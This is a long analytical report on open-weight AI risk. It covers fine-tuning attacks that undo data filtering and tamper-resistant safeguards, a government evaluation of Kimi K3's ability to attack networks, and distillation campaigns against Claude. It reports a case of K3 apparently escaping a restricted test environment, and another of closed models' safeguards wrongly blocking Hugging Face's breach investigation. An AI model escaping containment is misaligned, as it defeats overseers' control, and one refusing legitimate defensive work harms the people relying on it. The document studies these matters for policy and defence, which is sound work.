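O'Brien, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount of training. Anyone able to carry out 100 steps can usually continue for a few thousand more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated from the published running times that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing.

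The same researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on models that learn from proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, with little effect on other proteins, and the difference grew with model size. However, most of the loss was in one family of viruses, so the effect on individual families varied widely around the average.

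Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Larger models took more computing to retrain, which is encouraging, but even the most expensive case cost only $47 to $79. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a similar trend in language models. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, removing individual tokens made training on the unwanted subject 7,000 times less efficient. That result concerns how well filtering keeps knowledge out, and a model with very little knowledge of a subject can still be cheap to train on it.

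These low prices leave out the cost of obtaining suitable training material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, which had cost over $200,000 to create, together with its tests. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and recruit experts to assemble something truly dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of under $100 also assumes that the attacker already has the data and knows how to use it.

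If so, filtering protects best against people who lack expertise, the same people a dangerous model would help most. But that protection could disappear suddenly, because once one group has assembled the data and shared either the data or the retrained weights, nobody else needs to assemble it.

### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

The case for filtering biology is that much of the dangerous knowledge is specialized and comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove those documents and still have a model that writes well and can program. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues contrast such knowledge with general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request. A model doesn't need precise facts to be rude, and studies that filtered out toxic text did not produce the same durable protection.

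Cybersecurity knowledge is harder to separate from useful skills. Fixing a software flaw requires understanding how an attacker could use it, and Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defence as an open problem for filtering. Filtering out all the material that could help an attacker would probably also make the model worse at programming.

The gpt-oss tests support this distinction. Web browsing yielded useful information for the security puzzles only 4% of the time, and most failures came from poor planning and clumsy tool use, so missing facts were evidently not the main obstacle. As developers improve models' general ability to carry out long tasks, the models will likely get better at attacking computers too, and forbidding particular documents would not prevent that.

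Even in biology, partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. When it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that cut, it found no clear effect on biology scores. Casper and colleagues cite this as evidence that filtering can fail and that details of the method may matter. It is weaker evidence against thorough filtering, because a model can learn a fact from the half of the data that remains. Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in the result, because if the extra biology data made so little difference, attackers may gain little by putting it back.

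### Defences added after training

Newer work has not shown that the alternative, hardening a finished model, works. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack, so none of the defences withstood tampering.

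Part of the problem is how researchers tested their own defences. Hossain and colleagues note that inventors of these methods often claimed resistance to thousands of steps, but independent testers broke the best of them within several hundred. A defence may be tuned to the attack its inventor expected and fail against a slightly different one. *TamperBench* mostly concerns refusals and was not designed to test filtering, so its results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

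The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the available methods. It places two among the most important: curating the training data, which reduces the risk, and auditing with full access to the model, which measures it. Full access lets an auditor retrain the model as an attacker would. The paper rates current tamper-resistant fine-tuning poorly because training on a few dozen examples can undo it in minutes. Filters supplied alongside the weights are trivial to switch off, but they help honest developers avoid accidents.

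The researchers call these ratings best guesses, and the institute was partly judging its own work, because it had helped produce *Deep Ignorance*. The later protein experiment, also partly the institute's, gives a reason to rely less on filtering alone. It also strengthens the case for audits, because Maiwald and colleagues had to retrain the filtered models to discover how easily the effect could be reversed. The institute's list also includes the simpler option of not publishing the weights of high-risk models.

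### What can change after the test

A worst-case test measures the most that testers could get a model to do at the time. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues say that such hostile testing gives only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, because somebody else may find a stronger method. When that happens, the developer can repeat the test on the published weights and warn people about the result, but it cannot change the copies they have already downloaded.

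Wallace and colleagues listed several ways others might get better results than they did. Their software gave the model only a basic browser or command line, whereas other researchers had improved results by dividing a task among several agents. Their training data was small and contained no real examples of newly discovered software flaws. An attacker might also add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

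METR also noted that OpenAI's attacker had a limited budget, so the review did not cover a better-funded organization, such as a biology start-up, that retrains gpt-oss for legitimate reasons and publishes the result. That could give everyone else a more dangerous starting point than the one OpenAI tested.

Progress also makes old attacks cheaper. Suppose that reaching a dangerous level of capability with a certain set of weights costs $1 million when the developer publishes them, and that better methods and hardware halve the cost every year. After t years the cost is

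C = 1,000,000 / 2^t

which comes to about $31,000 after five years. The weights are the same as before, but many more people can now afford to misuse them. A developer who tests against a million-dollar attacker on the day of release has therefore covered some of this future progress, though not an unlimited amount.

Newer models may partly offset this effect. By the time an attack on gpt-oss becomes cheap, attackers may prefer a better model published by someone else, so the marginal risk from gpt-oss would be small. No one would be safer as a result. Better defences would help, and Wallace and colleagues call for investment in them because they think even small open-weight models may eventually reach High capability.

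Developers can allow for later improvements in retraining methods and tools by requiring a margin between the worst result they obtain and the level they consider unacceptable. Nobody yet knows how large the margin should be. It would have to cover the best methods and tools that appear while people still find the weights useful, and people were still downloading copies of the original LLaMA after three years.

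## Kimi K3: an outside evaluation days before the weights were due

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 in two steps in July 2026. On 16 July it made K3 available through its website, its apps and an interface for programmers, and promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, as promised (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). Late that night the company announced that everyone could now download K3 for internal research or build it into products (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], *月之暗面正式开源Kimi K3，人人都可下载部署*, 2026).

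K3 was therefore a hosted model for 11 days. During that time, Moonshot could have withdrawn it and kept the weights private if a serious fault had emerged. On 23 July, four days before the weights were due, two government bodies published an evaluation of K3's ability to attack computers.

### The two tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the tests together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of attack.

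ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for partial progress, and the most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the target.

The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company's network of about 20 machines. The evaluators give the model a foothold in the network and count how many of the attack's 32 steps it completes. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

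| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks in June. The 76% comes from the agencies' chart, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reproduces. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the agencies did not name the US models behind that average.

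K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten, so K3 appears to have been the first open-weight model to succeed. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

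Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. The 95% confidence interval for one success in ten runs from under 1% to about 45%. A low rate can also matter less than it seems, because an attacker can try again. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time, 22 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22). In the simulation, a failed attempt uses only computing time, but on a real network it might alert someone.

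The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop or carry out attacks. They had switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. The public versions of the US models had those safeguards on, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between what ordinary users could get from each product in July.

### What the assessment left open

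The agencies called their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to some of their usual tests, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route for the attacker. TechInformed adds that the later of the 32 steps require more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 does not mean that K3 did half the work.

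The agencies tested K3 only on cyberattacks, so nobody can infer from the results whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. They also could not retrain K3 to be as dangerous as possible, a test OpenAI had run on gpt-oss, because the weights were still private. A developer can run this test on its own before publishing the weights, but an outside evaluator must either get them privately from the developer or wait until everyone has them.

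UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* while K3 was still a hosted model. In it, UK AISI said it would wait until the weights were out to run its fuller set of cyber tests. The results would help people prepare their defences, but they would come too late to inform Moonshot's decision about releasing the weights.

Even so, the hosted period gave outsiders a better chance to influence the release than they had with GLM-5.2. Z.ai released that model with open weights on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. K3's weights were not yet out when it was evaluated, so an alarming result could still have changed the release plan.

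### Who could have stopped the release

Moonshot could have stopped the release, but it said it was using the interval to align technical details with hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source software, to "ensure a reliable rollout". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the release page on Hugging Face, set no safety condition for the release and showed a countdown in hours to 27 July, for which 1,821 people had requested a notification.

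Moonshot had commercial reasons to release the weights on schedule. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, has said he wants to win users through openness and wider availability than US competitors offer, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). The company was also short of computing capacity. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not meet demand, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports. The shortage limited both beneficial and harmful use of K3 until other companies could host it.

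UK AISI and CAISI evaluate models but do not license them, and neither had authority over a company in Beijing. The US government had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 a month earlier, but it had no similar power over a Chinese developer publishing its own weights. The Chinese government could presumably have intervened, but the Beijing Municipal Government was promoting the model and its forthcoming weights in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. On 17 July President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, although The Wire China notes that he also warned about AI in the same speech.

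There was also no agreed threshold above which K3 would have been too dangerous to publish. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, produced the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, so a developer was acknowledging a gap in its own field. The framework recommends stricter limits for open weights than for hosted models, because a hosted model's filters and access controls can reduce some of the risk.

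Without a threshold, the same results could support either decision. K3 was far behind the leading US models, which is reassuring to anyone worried about the most advanced attacks, but it was also clearly ahead of every earlier open-weight model the agencies compared it with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests that evaluations may be better at raising alarms than at providing assurance, and asks how anyone would then know that a release is too risky.

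Part of the answer is that a developer that waits can still publish later. Suppose that a delay for further testing would cost b in lost benefits, and that the tests have a probability p of revealing a fault that would cause D in residual harm. If the developer would act on the discovery, waiting is worthwhile when

pD > b

With the 500 units of residual harm from the earlier example and a loss of 10 units from the delay, p only has to exceed 2% to justify waiting. D should include only the harm that this release would add, so the case for waiting is weaker when a rival is about to publish something similar.

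### Use and misuse since the release

Downloading K3 is easy, but few people can run it. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and the model needs a powerful server with several specialized processors. Tse and colleagues argue that this concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups. Their argument is reasonable for now, but the hardware requirement offers limited protection because cloud companies can rent out the hardware or host the model themselves.

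Moonshot's licence requires some companies that sell access to K3 to sign a separate agreement with it, and larger commercial users to display its brand. These conditions help Moonshot earn money and recognition from K3, but someone planning to use the model for a crime has little reason to obey them.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes safety tests of a new family of open models, with K3 as a point of comparison. K3 answered the same 88 sets of English safety questions as the new models.

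There is little public evidence of harm. In July, before the weights appeared, a security researcher claimed that K3 had found unknown flaws in widely used software and written working attacks. IBTimes UK's *Kimi K3 Beat Claude at Coding, Now It's Allegedly Writing Zero-Day Exploits* reported that neither the software's maintainers nor Moonshot had verified this claim. In August, the US firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had left a restricted test environment without attacking outside systems, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. UK AISI blamed Frontier Security's test set-up and Moonshot declined to comment, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026).

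Neither episode was a crime against a real target. But the lack of known crimes is weak evidence that none has occurred, because Moonshot cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. If someone used a private copy of K3 in an attack, investigators would have no company records to request and might never learn which model the attacker had used.

### The argument over open weights

On 24 July, the day after the assessment, a group of companies published an open letter urging Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on open-weight models. The letter went from 25 signatories to 50 within a day, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. By August it had over a hundred, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

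The companies acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Their main argument, quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They also argued that when more people can examine a model, more can find its flaws and help fix them.

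Anthropic did not sign. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Anthropic says it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten calls this statement ambiguous. The industry expects open models to become dangerously good at hacking within a year, and the statement does not make clear what should happen to them then.

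OpenAI signed the letter, but it and Anthropic had reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open releases tied to unauthorized distillation, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. Signing the letter was compatible with that request, which concerned how a developer had trained its model. White House officials had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The companies involved also had commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells the processors that run open ones, and Hugging Face distributes open models.

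The companies have a good point about defenders, but it does not settle whether to publish a particular model. Attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. A defender may have to repair thousands of systems, while an attacker needs to find only one that is still vulnerable. The leading closed models were also much better at these tasks than K3, so defenders with access to them already had a stronger tool. Open weights are most useful to defenders whom closed providers turn away or cannot serve.

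The argument for restricting the release of weights is that nobody can correct or withdraw a published model. UK AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It does not propose a ban, and it recognizes that open models have substantial benefits.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington, considers government restriction a greater danger than open weights. It argues that open models lower costs, let people adapt AI to their needs and give customers an alternative to a few large companies, and that blocking American ones would make the country less competitive. A ban by the United States alone also could not have stopped Moonshot from releasing K3's weights. It might still have kept US companies from hosting K3, which matters because few people can run the model at home.

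### Waiting for the first disaster

*Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on open weights and doubts that they can last, but argues against trying to ban them now. It argues that governments are bad at preparing for disasters but quick to react once one has begun. It expects AI to make criminals slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, so the first serious incidents should be modest, and governments will respond before the worst ones become possible. Campaigning for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and probably fail.

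This is plausible for hacking, which happens every day, so victims will notice early if open models make it much more damaging. It is less convincing for bioterrorism because, as the writer concedes, attempts are so rare that there may be no early warning. Suppose the factor by which AI makes a bioterrorist more effective doubles every four months. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times would take about nine doublings, or three years. If attempts occur on average once every five years, there is roughly a 55% chance that none happens in that time. He replies that AI would probably also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

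A ban passed after a disaster can prevent new releases, but it cannot recall the models already in circulation, including the one that caused the disaster. Companies that expect a ban may also release more models before it takes effect. The strategy therefore works only if the models available at the time of the first disaster are too weak to cause a much worse one, even after years of better retraining methods and cheaper hardware.

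### The benefits of access that nobody can withdraw

The permanence that makes a dangerous release hard to correct is also one of the main attractions of open weights. UK AISI observes that they give users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. Fable 5's users had no such assurance, and lost the model in a single evening because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. K3 arrived a month later, as Chen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*. A company with its own copy of K3 can keep using it whatever Moonshot or the US or Chinese government decides.

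A fixed copy also lets scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Organizations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers can study the weights directly, as one of UK AISI's teams does.

Hugging Face benefited from open models in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July, it tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to help investigate. CBS News reports that their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. The company needed help immediately, and it could run these models on its own machines without anyone's permission.

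Closed providers could offer some of this benefit by approving trusted investigators in advance, much as Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos 5. But an organization that has never suffered an attack may not think to apply, and the provider can still refuse or withdraw approval. Open weights avoid this dependence on the provider's approval because the provider no longer controls how anyone uses the model, including attackers.

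The permanence of released weights also has a drawback for honest users. As Tse and colleagues point out, one flaw can persist in many products built on the same open model, because a repair helps only those who install it. K3 is also so large that most users will depend on a hosting company, which can stop offering it. They can then move to another host, which Fable 5's users could not do.

### How long withholding weights protects anyone

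If open models soon match the best closed ones, keeping a closed model's weights private protects people only for a while. UK AISI measured how long open models took to catch up in cyber ability by matching each new open model with an earlier closed one that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates. CAISI's comparison allows a similar calculation for GLM-5.2's general ability.

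| Tests | Open model | Comparable closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| General ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |

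UK AISI had found a delay of 6 to 10 months in cyber ability for open models released between January and September 2025. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 6 to 12 months for general ability, including a 2024 analysis by Ben Cottier of the research organization Epoch AI. The delay seems to have shortened, although the estimates cover different abilities and UK AISI's recent figure comes from only two open models. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models could do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

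K3 does not appear to have closed the gap with the best closed models. In *On Kimi K3*, written before the weights appeared, Zvi estimated that it was at least four months behind them overall, and most likely six. He also noted that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index of general ability was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 may have been further behind in cybersecurity, given its results on ExploitBench. UK AISI saw unusually large jumps in two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its 4-to-7-month figure does not predict when open models will match them.

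Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, took the narrowing gap as a sign that the balance between attack and defence was about to change. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which benefits if people see open models as dangerous, but his reading is close to UK AISI's. The institute describes the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards.

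A small change in the delay can matter a lot to someone who needs a fixed time to prepare. Suppose an organization needs six months to replace its vulnerable software, and starts when a closed model first shows what attackers will be able to do. If the delay is eight months, the middle of the older range, the organization finishes two months early. If the delay is five and a half months, the middle of the newer range, it is exposed for about two weeks. An organization that doesn't use the delay to prepare faces the same risk later.

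Withholding a single open model may protect people for less time than this. GLM-5.2's release and the publication of K3's weights were only 41 days apart, and Chen reported that another Chinese company, MiniMax, was planning a model of nearly the same size for as early as the third quarter of 2026. If Moonshot alone had withheld its weights, another developer might well have reached K3's level within months. If all the leading open-weight developers observed a limit, the protection would last longer, until someone outside the agreement caught up.

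## Claude's outputs as training data: the distillation campaigns of 2026

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, competitors can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers the developer sells. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude, its family of models. It banned the accounts it found, but it could not recover the answers those accounts had already collected.

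### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and then it picks one. In the best-known form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. For each token, a common form of the loss is

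L₁ = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose the teacher completes a sentence about an animal and gives "dog" 60%, "wolf" 30% and "fox" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. The loss is about 0.12. To reduce it, the student has to raise its probabilities for "dog" and "wolf" and lower the one for "fox", so a single example teaches it how plausible each word is.

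Claude's customers receive the words without the full probabilities, so all they can do is train a student to make those words more likely:

L₂ = −ln q(y)

where y is the token the teacher wrote. If it wrote "dog", the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and the student cannot tell that "wolf" was a closer second than "fox". A customer could ask again and count the answers, but would need about 100 of them to estimate the 10% for "fox" to within roughly 3 percentage points.

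With enough answers, both methods train the student toward the same result. If the teacher samples its words from p, the average of L₂ equals L₁ plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so the same student minimizes both. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A student model trained on this reasoning can learn how the teacher reached its answer as well as the answer itself, which gives developers a reason to hide the reasoning.

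### Alpaca's withdrawn demo

Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed in March 2023 how cheap distillation from text could be. The researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on them cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

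Stanford took its public demo offline about a week later because of hosting costs and weak content filters, as Quach (2023) reported in *Stanford sends 'hallucinating' Alpaca AI model out to pasture over safety, cost*. The 52,000 examples and the training recipe stayed online, so anyone with LLaMA's leaked weights could build a similar chatbot. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003, the teacher model, in January 2024, but developers could still train new models on its answers.

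### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, citing national security. On 23 February 2026 it published its first account of the campaigns, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. According to the company, three laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

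In June, Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign by people affiliated with Alibaba. In its letter, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

The numbers were much higher by September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows its figures for five companies, with daily averages calculated from them.

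| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February would take under six days. DeepSeek's share of the February total would take just over four hours at its July average.

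The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The campaign appears to have accelerated. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. But Anthropic may have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter, in which case the increase would be smaller.

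All these figures come from Anthropic, and they don't measure how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but Anthropic does not say how many. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up material it had already collected. One programming task can also involve many exchanges. If the average task took 30, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 5 million tasks.

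### After the bans

Banning accounts did not end the campaigns. In February, Anthropic wrote that whenever it banned one account, a new one replaced it. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. After Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Per-account limits would not have stopped all of this activity. At its peak, Alibaba averaged up to about 860 exchanges a day per account, and a strict limit would have reduced that. But in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six a day per account. Many honest customers send more than that. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them, so it can act against them all together.

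Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign unusually early, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax still launched its own model, and Anthropic cites the case as a rare chance to observe a campaign from data collection to launch.

An effective ban only stops further collection, and companies that never had an account can also obtain copies. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediary services those people used to access Claude. Banning SenseTime would not have removed those transcripts.

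Once a company has trained a model on Claude's answers, deleting the transcripts does not undo the training. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. A developer can still withdraw a model trained this way if it runs only on the developer's own machines, but the weights of Moonshot's K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 are already public.

The campaigns also exposed people who thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic found company plans, personal data and working passwords among the requests that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent to Claude. In one case DeepSeek forwarded credentials for a Russian government database. Even if the owners change their passwords, the personal data cannot be made private again.

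### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners who had seen the same activity. It traced some of the February accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The company says it gave technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. But it has given the public only counts and descriptions, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

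Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it sells the product it says these companies copied and uses the campaigns to argue for tighter US controls on exports of advanced chips. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's work. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's complaint about copying, but it isn't evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

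Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) on 25 June. Tian Feng, the former dean of a SenseTime research institute, told the newspaper that distillation was widely used and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". In 2025, DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation from OpenAI in material published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added such answers in the final stage of training its base model.

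China's government has defended the companies as a group. On 27 July its commerce ministry said that the US accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). In its introduction to the translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that the ministry denied the distillation while also arguing that it is common in both countries.

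The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that companies routinely use on their own models. Anthropic objects to the use of fraudulent accounts to distil someone else's models, and the fact that distillation is common does not answer that objection. The ministry also said the accusers had ignored the short interval between US and Chinese releases. A short interval makes it unlikely that a Chinese company built a whole model from a newly released American one, but the company could still have trained on the new model's answers late in development, or on its predecessors' answers earlier.

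In September the US government supported the accusation. The National Security Agency announced a joint advisory with the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, as CyberScoop reported, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry again called the allegations groundless and promised countermeasures if the United States acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

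The advisory is useful corroboration to the extent that the agencies had evidence beyond the reports of the companies that complained. Its claim about "the core" is harder to establish than the existence of the campaigns. Large numbers of exchanges show that a company wanted Claude's answers, but how much it gained depends on what a student model can learn from text.

### What a student can learn from a teacher's text

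An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found that cheap imitations of ChatGPT learned its confident, orderly style but not its knowledge. The models had up to 13 billion weights and were fine-tuned on as much as 150 million tokens of text, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the models scored little better than before fine-tuning, and training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help.

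Two results in the same study suggested that distillation could do more. Students did improve at a narrow task when trained on many examples of exactly that task, and starting with a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

By 2025 base models were much stronger, and teacher models had begun to produce long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports fine-tuning six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. One student model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same kind of base model by trial and error, without a teacher, and it solved only 47%.

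A capable student model may need far fewer examples than that. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models for 59,000 questions and kept the best 1,000. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on those 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 hardly improved the results further.

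These results are compatible with the 2023 study. Learning facts from a teacher model takes many examples, because each answer contains only a few facts. But a strong base model has already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and 1,000 worked solutions can be enough to train it to apply that mathematics. Distillation is therefore a poor substitute for building a good base model, and is most valuable to companies that can already build one, as the companies Anthropic accused can.

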